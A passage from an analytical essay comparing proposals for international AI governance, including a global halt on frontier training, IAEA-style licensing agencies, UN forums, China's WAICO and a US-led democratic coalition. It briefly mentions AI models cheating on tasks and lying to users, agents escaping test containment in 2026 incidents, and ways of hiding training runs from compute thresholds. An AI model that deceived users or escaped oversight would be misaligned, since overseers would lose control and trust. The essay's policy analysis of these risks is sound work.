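In June 2025, five months before MIRI's draft, Joep Meindertsma of PauseAI and seven co-authors published a different design in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025). They call it a "Compute Pause Button" and want to build as much of it as possible into the chips. Chips could stop at a set amount of computation, work only in fixed groups, or need a licence that expires unless an authority renews it. A registry would track the chips and their buyers, and export controls and production quotas would limit how many exist.

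Al Ramiah and colleagues compare their system to taxation, in which legislators write the tax code, employers withhold tax before paying wages, and auditors look for fraud afterwards. A locked chip works like withholding because it prevents the violation instead of punishing it. Most of their mechanisms come from earlier MIRI work, and they admit that some of the hardware is not ready. Scher and colleagues think robust versions could take two to five years to develop, which is one reason their own draft begins with on-site inspectors.

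The two designs also handle gains in training efficiency differently. Al Ramiah and colleagues would have experts lower the threshold whenever a model matched earlier performance with less computation. This avoids policing ideas, at least at first. If efficiency kept improving, though, the threshold would eventually reach computers that ordinary people own, which MIRI's research ban is meant to prevent. A global pause could probably manage without a research ban for a year or two, but probably not for decades.

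### The argument for a halt and its weak points

The case for a halt has four premises.

1. Superintelligence built soon would probably escape human control.
2. No company or country can remove that danger alone.
3. States can verify a halt well enough.
4. Delay costs less than the risk.

The first premise starts from the observation that developers do not write a model's goals, and nobody can read from its weights how it would act in an unfamiliar situation. Scher and colleagues add that developers have not solved even much easier problems, since users still trick models into giving forbidden answers, and models still cheat on tasks and lie to their users. The incidents of 2026 only partly fit this account, because people did stop the agents.

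The best objection is that developers could use AI models slightly better than today's to solve alignment, so a short pause, or none, would be enough. Scher and colleagues answer that a model weak enough to be safe may be too weak to solve the problem, while a stronger one poses the danger the research was meant to remove. They grant that the plan might work if the field were far more cautious than it is now. Their reply gives reasons not to rely on the plan, but it does not show that the plan would fail.

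They also argue, as a fallback, that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify a halt. Many more people can accept that than can accept that extinction is probable. But the 10% is a summary of expert opinion, not a measured failure rate like those engineers have for reactor parts, and the argument depends more on the fourth premise when the risk is smaller.

In support of the second premise, Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A halt by only the United States and China might last a couple of years before another country's developers caught up. AI executives describe the same problem. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that he would support a pause if he knew others would join, and Amodei said in February that he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down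 on similar terms, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. Such offers commit them to little while nobody else accepts, but they are what one would expect if the premise were true.

Opponents can argue from the same premise that if one holdout is enough to bring the danger back, one cheat is enough to defeat the treaty. Supporters can answer with MIRI's point that even the winner of the race would lose, but this removes the reason to cheat only for governments that believe it. Scher and colleagues concede that in mid-2025 neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough, and Trump's rejection of global rules since then suggests that Washington still is not. A coalition can do some good with half the relevant countries in it, but a halt would do much less because the other half would keep building.

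The technical evidence is strongest for the premise that a ban can be verified, because inspectors can track chips. Knowledge, however, spreads easily. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven, equal to roughly two years of normal progress at once. Scher and colleagues respond that few people matter here, because about 5,000 researchers work at the leading companies and most want to obey the law and keep their jobs. They admit that a handful of people with ordinary computers and a new approach could escape notice. The draft does not really solve this problem, although a new approach might take a small group a long time to develop.

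The draft depends on existing models being fairly harmless to run, and in August 2025 Scher and colleagues thought those models could do little to bring superintelligence closer. Sanders and Casar said in September 2026 that AI can now automate research into smarter AI. If they are right, inspectors would also have to check what finished models are working on, which is much harder than checking whether anyone is training a new one. That is an argument for acting quickly, but it may also mean that a treaty written for 2025 is already too weak.

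Critics most directly attack the premise about what would be lost through delay. Under the draft, people could keep using current models, and developers could still build systems for specific jobs such as drug discovery or driving. Scher and colleagues accept that the world would lose other benefits, the United States would lose its lead, and investors would lose money, but they do not quantify these losses.

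Whether a halt would save lives overall depends on the risk of extinction, the number of deaths that safe superintelligence would prevent, and the length of the delay. Suppose that superintelligence has a 10% chance of killing eight billion people, which is an expected loss of 800 million lives, and that a safe version would prevent a quarter of the 60 million or so deaths that occur each year. Both the risk and the share of deaths prevented are invented for this example. Each year of delay would then mean 15 million more deaths, and a halt would save lives overall only if it lasted less than about 53 years. With a 1% risk, the limit would be about five years. This rough calculation favours a halt by assuming that waiting removes the danger completely, and favours speed by ignoring everyone who would never be born after an extinction. Two people could therefore accept every fact in the draft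 and still disagree about whether to sign it.

A strike on a data centre to enforce the agreement could start the kind of war the agreement is supposed to prevent, especially if the owner has nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues reply that strikes would be a last resort and that an open threat makes them less likely. They cite the attacks on Iran's nuclear programme as precedent, but acknowledge that precedents show such measures are possible, not that they work. The threat is most credible against weak states, which are the least likely to build frontier AI. It is hard to see who would carry it out against the United States or China.

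Some people fear the power that a halt would create, since inspectors would watch laboratories, governments would track researchers, and two governments would hold the vetoes. Scher and colleagues answer that the present course could put superintelligence in the hands of between one and ten people, which they consider worse. That comparison is fair if the alternative to a halt is one company winning the race, but it is less reassuring to a country that has no frontier developers and would have no seat on the Council.

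### Does a ban in one country count?

Sanders and Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. Sanders was the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). The bill would forbid superintelligence permanently, pause advanced AI until a new federal department has safety rules in place, and then require federal approval before anyone deploys an advanced system. Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies could be forcibly dissolved, which the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026).

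The bill combines two of the four demands, a permanent ban and a conditional pause, and it sets an odd threshold for the ban. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Sanders and Casar, includes AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, while the press release on the bill's introduction describes AI that exceeds human performance across most domains. Matching people is a much lower bar, and some existing models might already be close to it, depending on whether "human" means an average person or an expert. According to *Superintelligence ban*, an online encyclopedia article, opponents of a ban say that nobody can draw a precise line between human-level AI and superintelligence, and the difference between the two wordings gives them an example. MIRI's draft has less trouble with this because inspectors would measure computation rather than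 intelligence.

This bill falls within the definition because its last part would commit the United States to seek agreements, work with allies and use export controls to prevent superintelligence anywhere. Casar said the aim was that "no one, anywhere" should build AI too powerful to control. Without that part, the bill would be a domestic safety law, and by MIRI's estimate it might delay superintelligence by only about six months. Even with it, the bill would bind only the United States. Sanders and Casar's summary does not make the ban or the pause wait for China, whereas MIRI's draft needs both the United States and China from the start. Supporters can argue that some country has to go first, and opponents can argue that going first would give up Washington's main leverage in negotiations.

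*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that the bill faced long odds in a Republican-controlled Congress. A safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind endorsed it, though the engineer said he was not speaking for his employer. Neither endorsement establishes either company's position.

In June 2026 the online magazine Persuasion published an essay credited to Andrea Miotti that argued for a treaty, and the political scientist Francis Fukuyama shared it. Sharing the essay does not make Fukuyama a supporter of a ban, since people also share essays they disagree with, and publishing it does not commit the magazine to one. Miotti belongs in this camp even if the credit is wrong, because his signed article in Time also calls for a treaty.

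## An international agency that inspects and licenses

Supporters of an international agency for AI would let companies keep building more capable models, as long as someone outside the company checks the work. Above some threshold, usually of compute, a developer would need a licence or would have to open its data centre to inspectors. The agency would do the checking itself or make sure governments did it properly.

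Suppose a company plans a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP. MIRI's draft treaty would forbid it, because its ban starts at 10²⁴ FLOP. A licensing agency would ask for evidence that the run was safe, inspect the data centre, test the model, and let the company continue if the results were good enough. The UN's scientific panel could only report on the run. According to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*, the panel called the Hugging Face break-in "one of the clearest real-world warnings yet" of a path to losing control of AI, but it cannot order OpenAI to change anything.

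If nobody knew how to show that a model was safe, a strict agency would refuse every application, which would amount to a conditional pause. In November 2026, Federico Fusco of Alfaisal University suggested a weaker alternative to licensing. Developers of models with serious hacking abilities would have to notify a regulator confidentially, assess the risks and limit access, but they would not need permission.

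Some recent calls are too vague to classify. A candidate for UN secretary-general wanted AI rules like those for nuclear weapons (AFP, *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons*, 2026). In Bridgetown, Guterres asked for "independent and credible oversight", which could mean inspectors or just a review committee (The Times of Israel, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026).

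### What the nuclear agency does

Most supporters take the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, as their model. It sets standards, inspects nuclear sites and helps countries use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes. Countries declare their nuclear material, and inspectors check these declarations through site visits, cameras, environmental samples and satellite images.

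National regulators, not the IAEA, license nuclear reactors. The IAEA's safety standards are largely advisory, and it cannot close a plant or fine anyone. If a country breaks its commitments, the IAEA's board can report it to the UN Security Council, where any permanent member can veto a response. The five nuclear powers that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises also choose which of their own sites to open to inspectors. An agency that could refuse a licence to an American or Chinese company would therefore be much stronger than the IAEA, and people who ask for "an IAEA for AI" do not always say whether they want it to have that power.

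In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, works out in detail how the IAEA's tasks would carry over to AI. Under this proposal, companies would declare their largest training runs in advance, and the owners of big data centres would report how people were using their chips. National regulators would check first. An International AI Agency would then compare companies' published safety policies with what they did, run remote checks on chips and eventually send auditors to the largest data centres. Members would also get help with skills and computing power, which would give countries without frontier companies a reason to join.

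A country that failed these checks could no longer buy large numbers of advanced chips. That might hurt more than anything the IAEA can do, because chips go out of date within a few years and a country without new ones would soon fall behind. It would hurt a country that made its own chips much less.

### Four designs

The idea predates the recent alarm about AI. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2020) proposed an International AI Organization that would begin as a forum for debate and gradually gain the power to make binding rules.

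OpenAI brought the idea of an agency modelled on the nuclear one to a wide audience. On 22 May 2023 three of its founders, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, suggested the IAEA as a blueprint, Quartz reported. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* proposed that any project above a certain capability or amount of computation should answer to an international authority. The authority could inspect systems, require audits, test for safety and restrict how developers released their models. Companies would adopt parts of the system voluntarily, and individual countries would follow. The founders also suggested that governments could agree on a maximum yearly growth in frontier capabilities, a form of pacing that an agency would enforce.

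They rejected a halt because it would take a "global surveillance regime", according to The Decoder, and even that might not work. Their proposed agency would need much of the same surveillance to find every project above the threshold, though developers who can get a licence have less reason to hide.

Robert Trager and colleagues proposed in 2023 certifying countries instead of companies. Belfield compares their plan with the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which audits a country's aviation authority rather than its airlines, and with the Financial Action Task Force, which reviews countries' rules against money laundering. Under Trager's plan, certified countries would refuse to import products made with AI from uncertified ones. Macron argued for a similar penalty in November 2026, saying that access to markets should depend on accepting the principles of the Paris Call,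 according to dpa-AFX.

Certification keeps foreign inspectors out of laboratories, so companies can protect their secrets and governments keep the power to license. But everyone has to trust the national regulator, which is least likely to be strict when its own government runs the project or badly wants a company to win. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) notes that bodies like ICAO sometimes check whether countries enforce their rules, and that inspecting large data centres would go further, towards what the IAEA does. Belfield also treats certification and international inspection as ends of a spectrum.

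A joint laboratory would build AI models instead of supervising the companies that do. The idea is based on CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, where governments pooled money for machines that none of them could afford alone. The cost of training AI models raises the same problem. Belfield estimated that a training run in 2030 could need a five-gigawatt data centre and hundreds of billions of dollars of investment.

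Supporters of an international AI laboratory disagree about what it should do. A laboratory for safety research could work alongside companies, but one meant to end the race would need authority to stop everyone else from training, so it would depend on a licensing agency or something equally strong. Belfield objects to the comparison with CERN because CERN's physics has little military use, while rivals could steal a frontier model and use it against the countries that paid for it.

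| Design | What outsiders check | Who decides whether a project goes ahead | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's authority | Projects above a threshold | The authority, at least for release | None specified |
| Certification of countries | National regulators | Each country | Loss of trade |
| Belfield's agency | Regulators, companies and data centres | Each country, under shared standards | Loss of advanced chips |
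| Joint laboratory | Its own work | Member governments | None for outsiders |

### Where the nuclear comparison fails

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Most of those that discuss an IAEA for AI stress how poorly the model fits.

The weakest objection is that private companies lead AI, whereas governments controlled nuclear technology from the start. IAEA inspectors already visit privately owned reactors, in Japan for example, under agreements with the government. There are also few AI companies to watch. Belfield counts five to ten that matter, and says many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three suppliers, while each of the sensitive goods that nuclear exporters control has between six and 59.

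Nuclear governance also followed Hiroshima, and governments have no comparable shared experience of AI. Belfield replied in 2024 that testing would settle how dangerous the models were. Two years later, governments have test results and a series of real break-ins, and the United States still rejects any global regulator. Better evidence has not been enough so far, but neither was Hiroshima on its own. The IAEA opened 12 years after the bombing and adopted its model agreement on inspections only in the early 1970s.

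The objection about copying is harder to answer. Belfield compares training a model with enriching uranium, which inspectors can watch, but the comparison no longer helps once training ends. Unlike reactor fuel, which is used up, a model's weights can be copied, and inspectors cannot count the copies. Belfield would therefore let only licensed organisations hold the weights and would monitor them. In 2024, however, no company met the third of five security levels defined by RAND, a US research organisation, so none could reliably keep out criminal gangs, let alone spies.

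Hatz also lists the IAEA's trouble with enforcement. Belfield answers that most assessments consider the agency remarkably successful at agreeing standards and catching violations. Both can be right, because an agency can catch violations without being able to stop them. This limit would matter more for an AI agency, since a country caught after training a dangerous model would already have the model by the time diplomats met.

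Hatz concludes that the nuclear comparison is useful even where it fails, because it shows what not to copy and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. That is a good reason to study nuclear history, but it does not show that an AI agency would work.

### What inspectors could check now

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rated 20 ways of using hardware to monitor AI or enforce rules on it. Several are ready, including visits to data centres, electricity readings and cloud companies' billing records. Software can also tell AI training from other work with 95% accuracy, but only where the customers cooperate. Nobody has systematically tested it on people trying to disguise their work.

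A few more tools are nearly ready. Inspectors could check where a chip is by sending it a signal and timing the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a slow reply would mean the chip might be further away than its owner claims. Ansari cites an estimate that such a system would cost less than $1 million over several years. Governments could also set up a register of chips without fundamental research.

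The tools that a treaty would need most are the least developed. These include the metered, licence-locked chips of the pause-button design and cryptographic proof that a training run went as declared. Ansari estimates a wait of six to eight years or more, with up to four years to develop the tools and another four for enough of the new chips to come into use. The few countries that dominate chipmaking could lose that position by about 2032 on Ansari's pessimistic estimate, or 2036 on the optimistic one. The ratings are one engineer's reading of published work, and Ansari acknowledges that secret projects may be further along.

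An agency founded today could therefore visit declared data centres, but it would have to rely on companies' own figures for the size of training runs, as regulators do now. A company could try to hide a run by splitting it between cloud providers. In one analysis that Ansari cites, an evader divides the 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP used to train BLOOM, a 2022 language model, into 58 jobs of 10²² FLOP. Splitting a run of 10²⁶ FLOP into jobs of that size would take 10,000 jobs, which would be much harder to hide.

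Developers can also get around a threshold more easily by training a large model, never releasing it, and using it to teach a smaller one that stays below the limit. An agency that only licensed releases would miss the large model. It would also have acted too late to stop the break-ins of 2026, which Biometric Update points out all happened before the systems reached customers. Belfield's regulators would start earlier, with risk assessments before training, but these help only if someone can predict what a model will be able to do.

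### An agency and an allied project in one plan

Belfield is hard to place because he wants an agency modelled on the IAEA and also a US-led project to build the models that it would inspect. His plan has four parts:

- national rules, under which regulators assess large training runs and eventually approve them
- an International AI Agency that brings those rules into line and checks that countries follow them
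- a Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose members sell large numbers of advanced chips only to countries that pass the agency's checks
- a partnership of the US government, its allies and leading Western companies that trains frontier models itself

Belfield prefers the F-35 fighter jet programme to CERN as a model for the partnership. The United States led that programme, and allies shared the cost and got access according to what they paid. Belfield admits that the F-35 became notorious for delays and overspending. In his plan, the United States would make the main decisions and consult its allies. If the project went well, chipmakers would sell it their newest chips first, or even exclusively, and private developers would join it or build smaller models.

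He thinks the agency would probably not include China, because of its rivalry with the United States, its anger at US chip controls and the fear of spying. So the plan is a regulatory agency for allies and a coalition against China. Belfield replies that existing controls cut China off from advanced chips entirely, while his agreement would offer a way back in. That is better than no offer, but China would have to satisfy a body run by its rivals. The United States made the Soviet Union a similar offer in 1946 with the Baruch Plan, which proposed international control of nuclear technology. Moscow rejected it as an attempt to lock in American dominance, according to one of the works Hatz reviews.

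The penalty is also weak against the project's leader, the United States. If the American project broke the rules, the agency could cut off its chips only if Taiwan, the Netherlands and others acted against their most powerful ally. Belfield doubts that the East Asian allies could defy a country they rely on for defence. Allies have already seen a decision in Washington affect users elsewhere. Biometric Update reported that Anthropic disabled two models for everyone for 18 days after a US directive in June 2026 required it to suspend foreigners' access, because it could not verify nationality in real time.

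Belfield ranks his proposed allied project against a private one and a purely national one on seven qualities. It comes first on five, including safety and peacefulness, second on security and last on feasibility. These are his own judgements, and the most doubtful is that the allied project would be the least adversarial. He argues that a government would struggle to plan a surprise attack in secret with several allies and companies involved, and that the project could show rivals some of its test results. But he also counts a clear lead over China among the project's advantages, and Beijing would fear that lead.

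The agency does not need the project, so someone could support the first three parts of the plan and leave frontier training to licensed companies. That would be a much clearer example of this position. But even that version has lost its starting point in the United States, a 2023 executive order that made developers report large training runs. Belfield built on that order, and Ansari notes that President Trump's administration revoked it in January 2025. The federal process is now voluntary, so apart from state laws such as California's, there would be few binding American rules for an international agency to align with those of other countries.

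## United Nations governance with every country at the table

Belfield's agency could begin with a few dozen members and would probably leave out China. Supporters of UN governance would object to that even if they liked every rule the agency made. They think who makes the rules for AI matters as much as what the rules are, so the rules should come from forums open to all states. They also count access to AI as part of governance, because a country that cannot use, test or understand the technology has little say over it.

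If the 40 countries with nearly all the large data centres signed a strict licensing treaty, people who mainly want inspections would be pleased. Supporters of UN governance would point out that about 150 other countries had no part in writing the treaty, although their citizens will live with the results. A UN forum needs every country as a member, even if it has no powers, whereas an inspection agency could work with few members as long as it has powers. One body can have both powers and universal membership, as the IAEA largely does. Coalitions offer access to chips or models as a reward for joining, while supporters of UN governance want every country to have a minimum level of access.

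The best-known supporter is UN Secretary-General Guterres, who in September 2025 described a system based on policy, science and capacity (*Secretary-General's remarks at High-level Multi-Stakeholder Informal Meeting*). Camelli and de Mooij of New York University argue for UN leadership (*Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, 2026). The Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, whose members include China, Russia and India, backed the UN's "core role" in AI decisions in 2025 (GMT8 Press, 2025).

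### What the UN's advisory body proposed

The fullest statement of the position is the United Nations report *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024). In October 2023, Guterres formed the advisory body that wrote it, with members from governments, companies, universities and civil society. The body examined seven international AI initiatives outside the UN, such as the OECD's AI principles and the Bletchley declaration. Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Britain and the United States had joined all seven, and 118 countries had joined none.

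| UN regional group | Countries in none of the seven | Countries in the group |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 48 | 54 |
| Asia and the Pacific | 44 | 54 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 25 | 33 |
| Eastern Europe | 1 | 23 |
| Western Europe and others | 0 | 29 |

The choice of initiatives affects this count. One of the seven was a G7 statement, so no more than seven countries could have joined them all. The advisory body left out UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics and two General Assembly resolutions, and it did not count a country as a participant just because the EU or the African Union had taken part. According to draft slides on the same research, published by UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, only nine of the 118 countries left out were among the top 60 AI nations. The initiatives had therefore excluded most countries, but few of those with much AI.

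The advisory body thought this skewed the agenda. It found that the main initiatives did little to address some regions' priorities, such as access to computing power and the use of AI in armed conflict.

The UN advisory body's seven recommendations include a scientific panel, a policy dialogue, an exchange for technical standards and a global fund. The fund would pay for shared computing, data and training, but not for frontier models. Developers could use it, for example, to build a small model that teaches farmers in their own language. The body estimated the need at $350 million to $1 billion a year, less than 1% of private AI investment in 2023.

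Even that would be hard to raise. The UN's Joint SDG Fund, which supports development goals in general, received $57.7 million from donors in 2023, and companies had given it a total of $83,155 since 2017. In July 2026 the South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, was still asking for financing and measurable progress in its statement *First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026).

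The advisory body did not recommend an international AI agency, because it thought nobody had yet made the case for one and governments had little interest in an expensive new organisation. It said states might reconsider if developers seemed likely to build uncontrollable systems, if nobody could trace AI systems to an owner, or if signs of superintelligence appeared. The break-ins of 2026 partly meet the first condition, since the tests failed to contain the agents. The advisory body also conceded that waiting for a threat to emerge may mean responding too late, which counts against its decision not to recommend an agency.

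### What the panel and the Dialogue have produced

The General Assembly created the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue in August 2025, but gave them less than the advisory body had wanted. The advisory body had proposed two dialogue meetings a year, and the resolution, which ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) quotes, set one for 2026 and one for 2027. The panel has a three-year mandate.

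One of the two co-chairs of the July 2026 meeting in Geneva, Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, had hoped for "AI's San Francisco moment", as IT-Online reported, meaning the conference where states founded the UN in 1945. The meeting produced a summary by the co-chairs, which records four areas of "emerging convergence", according to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*:

- AI can help development if countries build capacity and do not just get access.
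- Gaps in computing power, data and skills call for sustained investment.
- Human rights, and children in particular, need protection throughout an AI system's life.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is a good place to meet.

Few governments would object to any of this, but the preparations revealed more disagreement. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that the organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. This supports the claim that the choice of decision-makers affects the decisions. It also means that a government-run forum may neglect the risks that worry pause campaigners.

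The panel's preliminary report gave the delegates a shared set of facts. It attributed about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers to the United States and 15% to China. It found that the software tasks AI agents can handle are doubling in size every four to seven months, while reliable methods of control lag behind. The co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, chose not to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence. That probably makes the panel easier for rival governments to accept, but it leaves policy to the Dialogue, which has no decision-making power.

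### The New Delhi declaration

The organisers of India's AI Impact Summit, held outside the UN in February 2026, shared the concern with access. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reports that many people hoped the summit would help middle powers keep AI's benefits from going mainly to a few American and Chinese companies. Eighty-eight countries and organisations, including the United States and China, adopted the summit's declaration, and Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* later gave the number as 91.

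The *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), reproduced by the Embassy of India in Belgrade, contains the word "voluntary" ten times. Its signatories "take note" of a charter on affordable access to AI but don't promise to pay for any. On security, they recognise the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures". The Paris declaration of November 2026 contains firmer promises from companies, but only nine governments signed it. A demanding text is easier to write when fewer parties have to agree to it, though two declarations are too few to establish a rule.

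### China's version

China's government asks for many of the same things. In October 2023 President Xi Jinping presented the Global AI Governance Initiative, which says that all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI, whatever their size or political system. It opposes exclusive blocs that obstruct other countries' AI development, and it supports UN talks on creating an international institution to govern AI. The Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 backed the UN's panel and Dialogue and called for more help for developing countries with computing infrastructure and skills.

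On the day China published that plan, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) and warned of an AI "monopoly", according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China*. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. They agreed to follow the purposes of the UN Charter and promote beneficial, safe and fair AI, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Klerk.ru, a Russian business site, reports that there are now 38 signatories and that WAICO treats the UN as the central platform.

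Anna Sytnik, a member of a Russian expert council on the BRICS group of emerging economies, described the terms of the WAICO agreement in Kommersant's *Интеллектуальное большинство*. Any state may join, and each member has one vote in the council, which decides by consensus or, failing that, by a two-thirds majority. WAICO covers only civilian AI. Members settle disputes by consultation, with no compulsory arbitration. Sytnik says China wanted a new body because the UN gives 193 states a place to agree on principles but cannot provide chips, cloud computing or rights to use models. WAICO is supposed to match countries that need technology with those that can supply it.

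This offer suits what developing countries' governments say they want, and ten of the first 29 signatories were African, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization*. But participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise called WAICO more about optics than clear commitments, and noted that China has done more to build capacity abroad by releasing open-source models than through diplomacy. For a government with little money, a free model may well be more useful than a seat on a council, though publishing a model's weights also makes misuse harder to control.

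China also gains from these principles. If every country has an equal right to AI, US controls on chip exports look like a violation of that right. Xi made a similar point in July when he warned against stretching the concept of national security in AI, according to The Business Times' *Waico*. Wider use of Chinese models gives Chinese companies customers and influence over technical standards. Respect for each state's sovereignty shields China's censorship and surveillance from outside criticism. In a forum where every state has one vote, the United States cannot count on a majority.

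WAICO's rules favour the host too. Sytnik notes that the headquarters is in Shanghai and the Chinese government is the treaty's depositary. The agreement sets no limit on one donor's share of the budget, requires no public register of contributions, and provides no permanent independent body of scientific experts. Equal votes give members less influence if the staff who draft the proposals depend on one government's money.

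Whether China would let outsiders check its own laboratories is a better test of its intentions, and Sytnik describes nothing in the agreement that would require this. WAICO is also not yet a forum for everyone, since its founders include no G7 or EU country. Zerkalo.az reported, however, that in October China invited the EU to join, and UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico ahead of APEC summit* reported that in November it invited the United States.

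### Does inclusion bring legitimacy, and legitimacy compliance?

The United Nations advisory body admits that the UN is "far from perfect" but argues that the UN's unique inclusiveness makes it legitimate, meaning that people accept its right to make rules. If a few developers or their home governments made the decisions about AI, most people would live with the effects without having a say. This is a strong moral argument, and it doesn't depend on how dangerous AI turns out to be.

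However, a forum of governments represents people only indirectly. Tuvalu, with about 10,000 inhabitants, has as much voting power in the General Assembly as India, and governments that never hold free elections vote on behalf of their citizens. The political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished between legitimacy based on participation and legitimacy based on good results. A forum in which every country had a say could still lose the second kind if a disaster happened while its members were debating.

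The claim that legitimacy leads to compliance is weaker. The advisory body argues that red lines for AI, comparable to the ban on human cloning, will be enforceable only if the whole world accepts them and someone monitors compliance. Rules agreed by a club of countries would not bind a developer who moved outside it. This matters more as the cost of building AI of a given capability falls and more countries can build it.

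But the advisory body's own examples include rules that spread from a small group of countries. In 1989 the G7 set up the Financial Action Task Force and its money-laundering reviews without a treaty. Countries that ignore its recommendations lose standing with banks and investors, so even governments that had no part in founding it comply. The IAEA shows that a very broad regime can also have force, since 182 states have signed its comprehensive safeguards agreements. Both bodies check compliance, and countries that fail face consequences. Neither the UN panel nor the Dialogue provides such checks or consequences.

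Joining UN negotiations doesn't guarantee that a government can carry out what it signs. Speakers in Geneva said that many African states join treaties but do not implement them at home, according to the G20 Interfaith Forum's *The First UN Global AI Dialogue Day 2, Part 2*. Supporters of UN governance can fairly answer that this is why they want a capacity fund. But the fund would have little effect on the two countries with about 90% of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers, because they already have the capacity and lack a reason to accept limits.

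### Can a forum for everyone act in time?

The advisory body recommended a scientific panel in September 2024, and the panel published its first report 22 months later, in July 2026. If the length of tasks that agents could handle doubled every four to seven months over that period, those tasks became about nine to 45 times longer. The next Dialogue is ten months after the first, enough time for one or two more doublings.

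The UN can move faster, as it did in September 2001, when the Security Council ordered every state to criminalise the financing of terrorism 17 days after the attacks on the United States. But the Council has only 15 members, five of them with vetoes. The General Assembly includes every member state and has no vetoes, but its resolutions on such matters do not bind states. A treaty could combine the inclusion this position asks for with binding power, but it would bind only the countries that ratify it, and the United States or China could stay out.

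Supporters of the slow route say norms can guide behaviour before any law exists. Speakers at an event described by the Global Network Initiative said that norms, standards and meetings like the Dialogue give direction while regulation follows. One precedent is the ban on chemical weapons, which the advisory body traces from the Hague Conventions of 1899 to the treaty of 1993, but that took 94 years, during which the weapons were used on a huge scale in the First World War. A participant quoted by Tanner and colleagues made a more modest defence, comparing the UN's likely role to that of an orchestra conductor, coordinating bodies that already exist. That may be achievable, but it gives up on the UN making the rules.

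The American position is the hardest obstacle. The United States sent a senior adviser from the White House science office to Geneva, where she spoke about adoption, economic growth and liberty, and in September it agreed on an AI incident channel directly with China, outside the UN. Supporters can reply that the United States endorsed the New Delhi declaration and let the General Assembly create the Dialogue when Trump was already president, though both texts required very little of it. Supporters could also wait for another administration, but the Dialogue's last scheduled session is in May 2027 and Trump's term runs until January 2029, so other governments would have to renew the forum in the meantime.

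## Coalitions of allies and the democratic entente

Supporters of coalitions would begin with the states that already agree instead of waiting for the whole UN. These coalitions, or clubs, can be compared by what their members share, what they withhold, and how outsiders join.

An open coalition writes standards and hopes outsiders will adopt them, while a closed coalition protects its members' lead in AI. If China adopted every safety rule the members had written, an open coalition would have succeeded, but a closed one would still refuse to sell China its best chips.

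The G7's Hiroshima process is open to support from other governments. In 2023, under Japan's presidency, the G7 agreed on guiding principles and a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. Since 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, has published companies' own accounts of how they follow the code. Other governments lose nothing if they don't support the process, so they can easily accept the code or ignore it. Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement is partly closed, because outsiders would have to pass checks before they could buy chips.

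### The entente, step by step

Dario Amodei set out the entente in "Machines of Loving Grace", an essay of October 2024. North (2025), in *Some extracts from Dario Amodei's 2024 essay, "Machines of Loving Grace"*, reprints the main passages. Amodei feared that autocracies with powerful AI would overpower democracies and repress their own people more thoroughly than before. His plan has six steps:

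1. Democracies secure their supply of chips and of the machines that make them.
2. They scale quickly, meaning that they train larger models in larger data centres.
3. They block or delay rivals' access to the same chips and machines.
4. They use their AI to gain clear military superiority.
5. They offer AI's benefits to more and more countries, in return for support for the coalition's strategy of promoting democracy.
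6. The remaining adversaries, now isolated, find that they are better off taking the same offer and giving up competing with democracies.

Amodei compared the fifth step to Atoms for Peace, the US programme of the 1950s that helped other countries use civilian nuclear technology. The comparison also shows the danger of sharing technology that has military uses. The United States supplied Iran's first research reactor under that programme, and India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. A coalition could keep control of its models by selling only access to them, but the recipients would then depend on the coalition.

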